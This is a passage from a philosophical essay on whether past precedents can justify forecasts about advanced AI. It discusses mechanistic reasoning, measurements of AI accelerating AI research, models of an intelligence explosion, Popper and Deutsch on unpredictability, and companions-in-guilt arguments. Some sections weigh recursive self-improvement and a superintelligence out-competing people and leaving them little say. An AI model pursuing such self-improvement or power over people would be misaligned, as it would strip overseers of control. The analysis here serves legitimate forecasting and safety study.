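Ebtekar and colleagues partly answer the problem of language. They include the languages and software a forecaster already has in the forecaster's information, which settles which programs are short for that forecaster. But accessibility then depends on what people happen to have inherited, much like Goodman's entrenchment. They claim that no realistic rival will do much better than the ideal forecaster, not that it will be accurate, and they accept that it is not a practical algorithm. Schurz's more modest result is more useful for someone who has to forecast AI, because it concerns a list of methods that people can run.

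### Forecasts that repeat and forecasts that don't

Suppose a forecaster answers one yes-or-no question about AI each week, such as whether any model will set a new record on a benchmark, and learns the answer before the next question. The forecaster can draw on ten methods. One extends recent trends, another uses the history of earlier technologies, and a third rejects all precedents and always answers 50%. If the loss is the distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the method that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.5 every week.

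If the forecaster sets their weights for a hundred weeks, they will lose on average at most 0.11 more per week than the best method over that period. So even if AI breaks every pattern used by the nine methods other than the 50% method, the forecaster's average loss will be at most 0.61. If one of the nine works well, the average loss could be much lower. Someone who uses only the 50% method avoids the possible extra loss of 0.11 but cannot learn from the other nine.

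This is a good defense of using precedents in repeated forecasts about AI, and it doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which precedents are relevant. But the defense needs many rounds. A forecaster who makes one capability forecast a year would need a century to reduce the bound to 0.11. After ten years it would still be 0.34, which is a weak guarantee when always answering 50% loses only 0.5. Asking more questions each year helps if the answers arrive quickly enough to change the weights.

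The defense fails for an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction, because the bound limits only the average loss. If we added a question about extinction to the end of the weekly forecasts, a completely wrong answer would add at most 1 to the total regret, and the bound allows almost 11 over a hundred weeks. A forecaster could therefore be completely wrong about extinction and still satisfy the bound.

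A forecaster who uses the methods that did best on the weekly questions to answer the question about extinction is assuming that methods good at predicting benchmark records are also good at predicting extinction. The same problem arises if the forecaster puts extinction in a series of historical cases and uses the straight rule. Alexander's series of inventions would give a risk of 0%, and his series of human species would give 100%. Reichenbach's argument supports using the straight rule within either series, but the forecaster still has to judge which past cases advanced AI resembles to choose between them.

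## Whether reasoning from mechanisms escapes induction

A forecaster who can't decide which past cases advanced AI resembles may reply that they don't need to. Engineers can work out what a new computer chip will do from its design, without looking for older machines like it. If forecasts about AI can likewise be based on how AI works, someone could reject every precedent and still have grounds for predictions.

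### Yudkowsky on deep causes

Yudkowsky's *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008) gives a well-known version of this reply. It recommends asking "How does it work inside?" instead of what else a thing resembles. A chip adds numbers because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors, if they work as specified, will carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. The proof would hold even if no abacus had ever existed, and if the chip gives 5 for 2 + 2, an engineer can look for the faulty step. Yudkowsky contrasts this with people who build a neural network, a program of many simple connected units, and expect it to be intelligent because the brain is also a network. When it fails, they can't find the faulty step, because their mistake was to trust the resemblance.

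As a later commenter remarked, this second example "has aged poorly". Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should expect a neural network to think unless it was as similar to human brains as they are to each other, and that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how the algorithm produces intelligence. Today's leading models are neural networks that differ greatly from brains, and their developers still can't give that explanation. The developers got this far partly by extending a trend in which larger networks trained on more data kept doing better. Yudkowsky was right that a resemblance to the brain proved little, but not knowing of a mechanism justified only being unsure whether neural networks would work, rather than expecting them to fail.

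Later in 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that reasoning from mechanisms has limits. According to his *The Weak Inside View*, engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before its launch because they could predict each part precisely. For projects that resemble many earlier ones, the outside view does better, because planners are usually too optimistic. But when something is new and its underlying causes have changed, people using the outside view only end up arguing about which past cases count. The best anyone can do is think through the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions where the support strongly favors one side.

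Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Human engineers have kept this trend going, so he objects to extending it past the point where much faster minds take over their work. If those minds ran a million times faster, he expects progress to speed up, though he won't say by how much, and he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down.

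The conclusion is plausible, but it relies on experience. People know that engineers' thinking drives progress in chips because they have seen engineers make that progress. Yudkowsky also couldn't think of a historical case in which a trend line and this kind of causal reasoning had given conflicting predictions, so there was no record to show which predicts better. And Yudkowsky didn't claim that an observer of the lifeless universe would have foreseen the first self-copying molecule, let alone birds and people.

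Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that whether a feature is "surface" or "deep" depends on the question. A hammer's color and texture don't affect how hard it is to carry, but they matter a great deal to how good it would look on a wall. If Hanson is right, anyone who reasons from deep causes must first know which features matter to the question, and people usually learn this from earlier cases.

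Even Einstein, whom admirers of this style of reasoning often cite, used observations. In the discussion of the post *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*, its author argues that Einstein must have eliminated most possible theories before checking a few numbers, but tends to agree with a critic that Einstein still used ordinary experimental data.

### What a mechanistic argument contains

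*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes from start to finish. A prediction from a mechanism therefore needs premises about what its parts are, what each part does, and how the parts are arranged. It also needs the premise that nothing else will interfere.

In Yudkowsky's chip, the parts are transistors, and manufacturers test samples to find out whether they have made them correctly. Each transistor switches a current on or off depending on a voltage. Engineers know this from measuring earlier transistors and from physics, which rests on experiments. The arrangement is the wiring, which engineers can inspect, but they assume it will stay in place after the chip leaves the factory. They can then prove from these premises that the chip will add. The proof uses no induction, but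 it shows only what happens *if* the transistors work as specified, and people need induction to support that condition.

The premise that nothing will interfere with a mechanism is often the hardest to support, because it concerns everything outside the diagram of that mechanism. In 1978 Timothy May and Murray Woods of Intel traced random errors in memory chips to small amounts of radioactive material in the chips' packaging. The circuits' logic was sound, so studying it alone would never have revealed the cause. Engineers trust that nothing will interfere with a chip mainly because they have run many similar chips and dealt with whatever went wrong.

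A mechanistic argument replaces one induction about a whole system with several about its parts, and each of these needs its own fact to justify it. This is often a great improvement. For example, manufacturers have tested enormous numbers of transistors, even though nobody has tested next year's chip.

### The extrapolator's circle

People often study a mechanism in one system to learn about another, as when toxicologists test chemicals on rats to find out what they do to humans. In *Across the Boundaries*, Daniel Steel (2008) calls one problem with this the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism found in rats also works in humans, researchers seem to need to know how it works in humans, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need to study rats. Likewise, to know whether the mechanism that makes today's models helpful would also work in a superintelligence, we seem to need to know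 already how a superintelligence works.

Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin B1, a mold poison that causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. Some liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a compound that can damage DNA, and others can neutralize that compound first. Mice neutralize it much more effectively than rats do. Toxicologists can examine this stage in human liver tissue, without waiting decades to see who gets cancer, and they find that humans are more like rats. They can also skip some of the earlier stages, because any difference there that affected the result would also show up later, for example in how much of the poison binds to DNA.

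This breaks the circle, since researchers need to know only part of how the mechanism works in humans. But they also need to know where differences are likely, which toxicologists have learned by comparing many chemicals in many species. A person who rejects every precedent about AI has no such experience to draw on. Everyone else has a problem too, because researchers can examine human liver tissue but not a superintelligence, which does not exist yet. The nearest substitute is to test each new model at the stages where it is most likely to differ from the last one.

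### AI that does AI research

One argument from mechanism has become central to AI forecasts: AI systems do AI research, this speeds up AI progress, and AI capabilities then rise sharply. The evidence for these three claims varies a great deal.

AI systems do some AI research. At Google DeepMind, they help scientists design, train and debug the next generation of AI systems, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

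Helping with these tasks doesn't show that AI systems can come up with important new ideas. They may well differ from human researchers at the invention stage, so on Steel's approach that stage has to be tested separately.

Even if AI does most of the work, progress may not speed up much. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that if nine-tenths of the components of a process become faster and the rest don't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − *p*). If AI does half the work, the speed of progress can at most double.

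AI assistance can even slow people down. The *June–August 2025 progress report* from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a trial in which software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The developers thought the tools were making them faster. By METR's *February 2026 progress report*, newer models seemed to speed developers up, although METR's trial method had become unreliable. Researchers had to measure the effect to find out when tools that write code save programmers time, even though it sounds obvious that they would.

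The best evidence that AI now speeds up progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

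METR measured the faster improvement at one company, mostly on tasks with clear answers. The claim that AI caused most of it is an inference from evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Google DeepMind also credits AI with some of its recent progress. The News International reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29. This fits METR's finding, but it is an executive's account of the lab's own work rather than an independent measurement.

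### From faster progress to a sharp rise

Nobody has observed the sharp rise in capability that the argument predicts. Support for it comes from models of how research works. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's finding how much AI is helping researchers. Capability depends on computing power and algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Cotra estimates that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before.

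Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to

√(labor × computing power)

Doubling or tripling this pace with the same computing power requires four to nine times as much effective labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

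Only Cotra's starting figure, the doubling, is a measurement. The factor of ten depends on the assumed formula, and Cotra calls that factor very uncertain. If labor mattered less and the pace of discovery grew only with the cube root of labor, tripling the pace would take 27 times as much labor instead of nine. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost from AI, which fits the estimate of ten. But self-reports like these were wrong in METR's 2025 trial.

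Cotra says that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A simple model shows how much this depends on compounding. In the model, the first doubling of capability takes a year, and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times more capable.

| *r* | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
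| 0.5 | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 6.5 years |
| 1 | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 16 years |

If better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down, *r* is below 1. Small differences in *r* matter a lot over ten doublings but are hard to detect over one or two. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is a reason to take a low *r* seriously for the near future, but it is much weaker evidence about the tenth doubling.

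Thorstad thinks that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far too much about growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. Rapid growth can also end for other reasons, such as a shortage of energy or materials. A 1960 model of world population predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

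Thorstad also criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers for using a single example, Alan Turing's early work on computers, to argue that smarter designers will keep producing proportionally smarter systems. A single example doesn't show that a trend will continue. The same objection applies to extending one year's acceleration at one company over many doublings. METR's finding doesn't refute Thorstad, who allows that diminishing returns may do little to stop progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His main objection is to growth that continues over many orders of magnitude.

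Thorstad's evidence consists of precedents. Someone could reply that drugs and chips are irrelevant because AI researchers are different. Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the nature of the problems, whoever is working on them. That is a claim about a mechanism, and its credibility comes from the records of drugs, crops and chips. Cotra relies on the same pattern when adjusting the estimate for ideas getting harder to find. So someone who rejects every precedent can dismiss Thorstad's objection, but also loses the model of research that makes a sharp rise seem likely.

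### The record of model-based predictions

A forecaster might defend reasoning from mechanisms by pointing to its track record. The usual historical evidence is *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), which concluded that predictions from models are better than expert judgment. It examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed with each other about as much as non-experts did, and over a third of all the predictions put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when people made them.

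Armstrong and colleagues also examined five famous predictions in detail. The main success for models was a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which made many predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, of which 42% were "true" or "weakly true". The researchers found this impressive because the predictions were often quite specific. Kurzweil himself had counted 102 out of 108 predictions as correct, so the researchers recommended trusting his model more than his judgment.

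But the model that did well was Kurzweil's extension of Moore's law and similar trends, not a mechanism. Armstrong and colleagues call such models non-causal because people can use them without knowing why the trend holds. They judged Kurzweil's causal theory, the Law of Accelerating Returns, which was supposed to explain the pace of both evolution and technology, almost certainly wrong. Their evidence therefore favors trend lines, including the one that Yudkowsky warned against extending too far.

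Another of their cases doesn't favor models. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no expertise in AI, correctly predicted that AI researchers' optimism would fade. He relied partly on the outside view, pointing to a pattern of early successes followed by disappointment.

The claim that models beat experts itself rests on a track record. That record consists of a few cases that the researchers picked because they were famous, along with studies of experts in other fields. It supports forecasts about advanced AI only if those forecasts resemble the earlier ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show how reliable its methods are, and that nobody has independently validated its influential models.

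### Tested parts and an untested whole

Mechanisms can still support predictions about things that have never happened. Engineers calculated how to send a rocket to the moon before anyone had done it. They had already fired rocket engines on test stands, and astronomers had been testing Newton's law of gravity for more than two centuries. These thorough tests of the parts gave people good reason to trust a prediction about the whole.

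The parts of the argument about AI research are much less evenly supported. Developers see AI write code every day, and METR has measured faster progress at one company, but nobody has seen progress keep accelerating through ten doublings. Breaking the forecast into parts shows which further evidence would help most, such as tests of whether models can invent new training methods. This approach doesn't help someone who rejects every precedent, because an engine on a test stand is a precedent for the engine in the rocket, and today's models are precedents for the systems they may help to build.

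## Arguments from experience that the future will be less predictable

Predictions about nature usually assume that no one will interfere. Engineers could calculate the path of a moon rocket partly because nobody was going to move the moon. In *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, Ćirković and Walker (2021) argue that this assumption is becoming less safe, and that experience will be a worse guide wherever intelligence is at work. They base this on experience itself, not merely on the fact that the future is new.

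### The pessimistic meta-induction

In 1945, astronomers correctly forecast that Halley's Comet would make its closest approach to the sun on February 9, 1986. Ćirković and Walker think that a 2020 forecast of its next closest approach, on July 28, 2061, deserves less confidence, even though it was also made forty-one years ahead and with better instruments and theories. By 2061, many countries and private companies will probably be able to knock the comet off course, which nobody could do when it passed in 1910. Ćirković and Walker imagine a Society for Thwarting Astronomical Predictions doing so out of mischief, though this is unlikely.

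They generalize from this example to argue that people will become less able to predict the universe, because technology brings more of it within reach of intentional action, and whatever intentional action can affect is harder to predict. They call this the pessimistic meta-induction because it is an induction about how well induction will work. As evidence that intelligent behavior is hard to predict, they cite the poor record of the social sciences. Edmond Halley correctly predicted in 1705 that a comet would return in late 1758 or early 1759, whereas Karl Marx's prediction that capitalism would collapse failed. Even in climate science, physical models differ from each other much less than scenarios of how societies will behave do.

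Three imaginary universes illustrate a decline in predictability. Each is a deck of cards that someone turns over one at a time. In the first, nobody reshuffles the deck, so the cards keep coming up in the same order. In the second, someone reshuffles after each full pass, and in the third, after every card. After seeing one full pass, a player with a perfect memory could guess all of the next 52 cards correctly in the first universe. In the second, the player would average about 4.5 correct guesses, mostly near the end of the deck, and in the third, only one. Ćirković and Walker think our universe is moving from the orderly deck toward the shuffled ones, though they don't try to measure how fast. Even in the third universe, the player can expect about a quarter of the cards to be hearts.

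### Disbelief instead of suspended judgment

Hume found no reason to believe or disbelieve that nature is uniform. Ćirković and Walker claim to have a reason to disbelieve it, a position they call "Skeptical-Dogmatism". Their position covers less than Hume's, though it sounds more extreme. Hume's doubt applies to every inductive inference, including the inference that the sun will rise tomorrow. Disbelief needs evidence, so it extends only to the patterns that the evidence shows to be at risk. Anyone who relies on that evidence must also trust some inductions.

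The useful part of the argument is its claim that the patterns that will end are those intelligent agents can disturb. The example of rockets isn't needed to show that some patterns end, since everyone who reaches 40 stops having birthdays under 40.

That claim seems too broad to me. Intentional control often makes things easier to predict. A thermostat keeps a room at a steadier temperature than the air outside, and a dam can even out the flow of a river. A government that wanted Halley's Comet to arrive on time could correct its path. Predictability depends on whether forecasters know the controller's goal and how well it can achieve it. If they know that a thermostat is set to 20°C, they can predict the room's temperature without predicting when the heating will switch on.

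### Using induction to limit induction

Experience can be used to argue that experience will become a worse guide. Ćirković and Walker call this a prediction about predictions, in reply to the worry that such an argument undermines itself. A weather forecaster could say, without contradiction, that the weather will be harder to forecast from now on, and someone might have good evidence that a dealer is about to start shuffling the cards.

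This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the argument also includes a prediction that technology will advance. Technological advance depends on human behavior, which is hard to predict if the argument is right. Ćirković and Walker admit this and reply that their prediction is very imprecise, like predicting that a coin won't land on its edge. The reply is fair, but it makes their conclusion imprecise too, so a forecaster can't use it to work out by what date a particular pattern will fail.

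A partial limit on induction is consistent because it doesn't reject the patterns that support it. The spread of technology and the poor record of social forecasts can both continue while other patterns break. A total limit would reject its own support. Suppose someone concludes from many failed forecasts that no past pattern supports any prediction. Those failures are themselves a past pattern, so if they support the conclusion, it is false, and if they don't, it has no support.

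The skeptic could say that they are only using their opponents' standards against them, without accepting those standards. But the record is mixed by those standards, since eclipse forecasts keep succeeding. The skeptic might instead expect past patterns to reverse, a rule philosophers call counterinduction, which Henderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Counterinduction can even be used to support itself, because it has mostly failed so far and so should now succeed by its own logic. But someone who expects AI to do the opposite of whatever earlier technologies did is still using those technologies as evidence.

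Ćirković and Walker say that their conclusion limits predictions but doesn't imply that none are possible. They also answer the objection that natural science predicts only what happens in nature, so it hasn't failed if someone catches a falling apple. They agree that its predictions about purely natural events will probably improve, but expect fewer and fewer events to be purely natural. For example, by 1986 at least two countries could have sent nuclear missiles at Halley's Comet.

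The other objection is that social science might become better at prediction, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. Ćirković and Walker concede that their hypothesis would then fail. They think such progress is unlikely, because societies depend on inventions that nobody can foresee in any detail. They add that people might not understand such a science, just as a rat doesn't understand the experiment it is in. But people could benefit from it without understanding it. Most people who rely on weather forecasts couldn't explain the models behind them. They trust the forecasts because of their record, and could come to trust an AI system's forecasts for the same reason.

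Ćirković and Walker advise people making plans to act like an investor who can't predict the economy and so spreads money across shares, bonds and property. This is sensible advice about AI too, but following it requires some idea of which outcomes are worth preparing for.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper tried to show by logic alone that the course of history is unpredictable. naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from the 1957 preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict that growth scientifically, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who predicted a discovery in full detail would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. He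 later offered a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

Popper meant his argument to rule out social predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the outcome. Economists can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the argument gets its force from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any such knowledge. Similarly, a professor can truthfully tell students that they won't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, without proving that the exam contains such questions. People can also foresee inventions in outline. Some predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing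 how to build it.

The excellent evidence that major surprises will continue comes from history. In 1894, as noah's notes recounts, the physicist Albert Michelson announced that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws. Relativity and quantum mechanics soon followed. A person who rejects every precedent about AI can't use such cases to show that AI will bring surprises too. They have only Popper's definition, which doesn't establish whether advanced AI will depend on future discoveries.

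### Deutsch on prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch takes Popper's argument further. In the interview *Against Bayesianism*, the podcaster Joe Walker asked him why the future of civilization is unpredictable. Deutsch replied that nobody forecasting energy production in 1900 could have included nuclear power. Even a forecaster who had been told about it might have concluded that the world would need much less fossil fuel by mid-century, because they couldn't have foreseen the movement against nuclear power. Deutsch also has his own version of the comet example, in which astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars unless people learn how to move the planet and decide to do it.

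Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. He counts probabilities as prophecy if new knowledge will affect the outcome. So he accepts calculations of the risk from asteroids in the asteroid belt, but rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Ord attributes the largest share of that risk to AI. Deutsch's argument also counts against forecasts of recursive self-improvement, because they depend on what future researchers, human or artificial, will discover.

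Moore's law suggests that this is too strict. The trend held for decades because engineers kept making inventions that nobody could have described at the start. People who extended the trend predicted the result well without knowing what those inventions would be. Their forecast succeeded for so long that it is hard to believe they had no good explanation and were lucky, as Deutsch could say.

If Deutsch is right, his argument rules out reassuring probabilities as well as alarming ones, though he doesn't always seem to observe this. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a LessWrong post about a talk he gave in 2011, quotes his claim that attempts to extract unknowable answers from existing knowledge will be "biased towards bad outcomes". The post asks how anyone could know the direction of the bias if the answers are unknowable. One reply is that forecasters can see a problem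 before anyone has found its solution, but they also can't see dangers that nobody has invented yet. In the interview, Deutsch says that no civilization has ever fallen from creating too much scientific knowledge, while many would have survived with a little more. He says this partly to answer people who reason from records, but it is itself a precedent, and his case for faster progress is weaker without it.

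### Acting on a theory that has passed its tests

Popper and Deutsch would say they don't need precedents, because they think science doesn't use induction. On their view, scientists guess at theories and then try to refute them, and a theory that survives when its rivals are refuted has not become more probable.

Deutsch's favorite illustrations seem to involve induction anyway. He praises an argument in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas* that there must be land around the South Pole. Icebergs are especially common there, and they form only from glaciers, which lie on land. Deutsch finds no induction in this, since Verne doesn't argue that explorers have found continents everywhere else. But Verne assumes that southern icebergs form the way northern ones do.

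The same problem arises whenever someone acts. Deutsch says he wouldn't step into motorway traffic, because the theory that he would survive looks false. That is a reason to stay off the road only if cars will go on injuring people as they have before. Frederick (2020) makes this objection to Popper in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*. Popper held that it is rational to act on the theory that has best survived testing, but this makes sense only if that theory will go on succeeding. Popper even wrote that it is reasonable to act as if the future will in many respects be like the past.

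Frederick wants to keep Popper's rejection of induction, and so gives up the advice to act on the best-tested theory. Frederick says people can rationally act on that theory but can also rationally act against it, as Galileo did when he built a telescope that the best optical theory of the time ruled out. Frederick adds that someone who wants to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies needn't jump from a tenth-story window, because there are other ways to test it. But the only reason to prefer those other ways is that the law will probably hold. Without induction, a company choosing which AI system to release would likewise have no more reason to choose one that passed its safety tests than one that nobody had tested.

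Norton argues in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that Popper's account also misdescribes science. When skeptics attacked evolutionary theory and climate science, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defended them with sustained inductive arguments from the evidence.

### A foreseeable win with unforeseeable moves

A forecaster can sometimes predict what an intelligent agent will achieve without predicting how. The LessWrong post on *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* gives the example of a strong chess program. Only someone at least as good at chess could predict all its moves, but a weaker player can still be confident of losing to it.

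In the standard Elo system for rating chess players, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points over many games, counting a draw as half a win. An 800-point lead raises this to about 99%. The formula uses no information about the moves, but it does use ratings, which come from past games, so predicting a win relies on precedents. It also relies on knowing that the program is trying to win, just as predicting the temperature of a heated room relies on knowing the thermostat's setting.

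The example supports the prediction that if an AI system far more capable than people competed with them for something that skill could secure, it would probably get it, even if nobody could foresee its plan. Skill can't secure every outcome, since even a superintelligence could do no better than draw at tic-tac-toe against a person who plays perfectly. The example also gives no reason to think that an AI system would compete with people, because a chess program's goal is known before the game starts, while the goals of a future superintelligence are not.

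Ćirković and Walker think people could no more predict a world run by much more intelligent beings than apes could predict ours. That may be true of the details, but the comparison also supports a broad prediction that people would have little say in such a world, just as apes now have little say over what happens to their forests.

The two arguments therefore count against some predictions about advanced AI more than others. The prediction that it will need energy to run survives both, because well-tested physics explains why and people can't change the laws of physics. A prediction of which training method will work best in 2035 fails on both, since it would require anticipating both an invention and the choices of many competing developers. A rough forecast that training will get cheaper survives the pessimistic meta-induction, and fails Deutsch's test only if Moore's law did too. A precise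 probability of extinction does badly on both. Deutsch would reject any figure, high or low, while Ćirković and Walker's argument would allow a wide range, and evidence about what AI systems are trying to do could narrow that range.

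## Whether skepticism can be confined to AI

Many people who doubt that anyone can predict the effects of advanced AI still check the weather forecast and drive across bridges. A critic might ask why their reasons for doubt don't apply to weather and bridges too. This is a companions-in-guilt argument, in which the critic argues that an objection to one belief applies equally to other beliefs the objector keeps.

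### Companions in guilt

The name comes from metaethics, which studies what moral judgments are and whether they can be true. In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that people who make moral judgments are trying to state facts, but that there are no moral facts. He thought the best move for his opponents was "to look for companions in guilt", meaning other beliefs with the same supposed flaw. Cowie and Rowland's *Introduction* to a collection of papers on such arguments gives an example. Suppose someone says that there are no moral facts because people disagree so much about morality. Scientists and young-Earth creationists also disagree about whether the Earth is about 4.5 billion or about 6,000 years old, but neither side concludes that it has no age.

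The argument has two premises. The companionship claim is that the objection, if it works at all, works equally well against the companion. The costliness claim is that the companion is innocent, or at least that rejecting it would be very implausible. If both are true, the objection contains a mistake, although the argument doesn't show where.

A skeptic about AI precedents can try to avoid general inductive skepticism by denying that those precedents are relevantly like other inductive evidence. A similar dispute arises in ethics, where some philosophers defend morality by comparing it with mathematics, because numbers, like moral properties, have no location and cause nothing. Their critics answer that scientists need mathematics to explain ordinary events, which gives it support that morality lacks. Lillehammer, in *Companions in guilt*, illustrates how a shared feature can mislead by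 imagining someone who believes in "girds", silvery birds with gills, and defends the belief by pointing out that fish have gills too. The defense fails because gills are a problem only for an animal that lives in the air.

The other way to resist a companions-in-guilt argument is to reject the companion as well. Some philosophers argue that if there are no objective reasons to act morally, there are no objective reasons to believe anything either. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) concludes that this argument has little force against people who already reject both kinds of objective reasons.

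The charge that rejecting every precedent leads to global collapse has the same form, with ordinary forecasts as the companions:

- If being new takes away the support for forecasts about AI, it also takes away the support for forecasts of tomorrow's weather.
- Forecasts of tomorrow's weather do have support.
- So being new doesn't take away the support for forecasts about AI.

Tomorrow's weather is also new, so someone who doubts every forecast about AI needs a better reason than novelty, though this doesn't show that any of those forecasts is right. They could accept that weather forecasts have no support either, but that is general inductive skepticism. Or they could reply that novelty undermines forecasts about a machine that can outthink people but not forecasts about tomorrow's weather. That reply is more promising, but it makes the machine's ability the reason for doubt instead of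 its novelty.

The most effective comparison for AI forecasts is a forecast that the objector already relies on. For example, a manager who budgets for cheaper AI models next year can't consistently say that nobody can predict anything about AI. Eclipse forecasts are clearly justified, but they differ from AI forecasts in so many ways that an objector can easily deny that doubting one means doubting the other. Twenty-year political forecasts are more similar to AI forecasts, but many people doubt those too.

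### Observable things that nobody has observed

In 1980, Bas van Fraassen drew a line within science between observable and unobservable things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, he held that science aims only to be right about observable things, and that accepting a theory requires no belief beyond that. A thing is observable if people would see it without instruments under the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons qualify because an astronaut could get close enough to see them, but viruses don't because people can detect them only with instruments. Van Fraassen meant this as an account of science's aim, not a rule about what individuals should believe, though he was himself agnostic about unobservable things.

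Paul Churchland called the line between observable and unobservable things "only very feebly principled". People can change their location but not their size, and Churchland saw no reason why this accident should matter so much. If people could shrink but not travel, viruses would be observable and distant moons might not be. Van Fraassen replied that the limits of experience should affect what people believe, because experience is their only source of information about the world. He said he wasn't claiming any difference between the things themselves.

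Another objection is closer to the dispute about AI. To believe that a theory is right about everything observable is to believe that it will fit observations nobody has made yet. Gideon Rosen pointed out that current evidence doesn't favor this belief over the more cautious one that the theory has fit every observation so far. So if it is wrong to believe in viruses because that goes beyond the evidence, it is also wrong to expect the theory to fit next week's observations. Van Fraassen had also worried, in a passage that Norton quotes in *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), that "by parity of reasoning" his own arguments would rule out every conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, a result he called "quite unacceptable".

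One of his replies was that taking a small risk doesn't oblige anyone to take a larger one. This is fair, and by the same reasoning a forecaster can predict next year's test scores without predicting what a superintelligence would do. But it doesn't explain why the small risk is worth taking.

In 2003 van Fraassen and Bradley Monton gave a reason to go beyond the evidence. If science aimed only at the truth about what people had already observed, scientists would have no scientific reason to try experiments that produce something new. This explains why scientists want to go beyond the evidence, but not why the evidence would support doing so. Someone could similarly say that they need weather forecasts to plan their week and can do without forecasts about AI. But a government deciding whether to regulate AI needs forecasts about AI too.

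By 2007 van Fraassen was denying that induction exists, and he said that any reason for limiting belief to the observable would have to be at least partly something other than evidence. Norton concludes that a general skepticism about induction had been behind the view all along. If so, van Fraassen kept his distinction between the observable and the unobservable only by accepting that beliefs about both go beyond what evidence can support. Someone who defended skepticism about AI this way would have to accept that beliefs about the weather also go beyond the evidence.

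### A past that nobody saw

Ken Ham, who runs the creationist organization Answers in Genesis, distinguishes observational science, which deals with what people can test and repeat now, from historical science, which deals with past events that nobody can observe any longer. In *It's Not About the Evidence!*, Ham (2023) says that historical science is all interpretation, so people who start from the Bible will read the same evidence differently from people who don't. Reasons to Believe, a Christian group that accepts an ancient Earth, says young-Earth creationists make this distinction because they trust experiments done in the present but object that inferences about the past assume the laws of nature have never changed.

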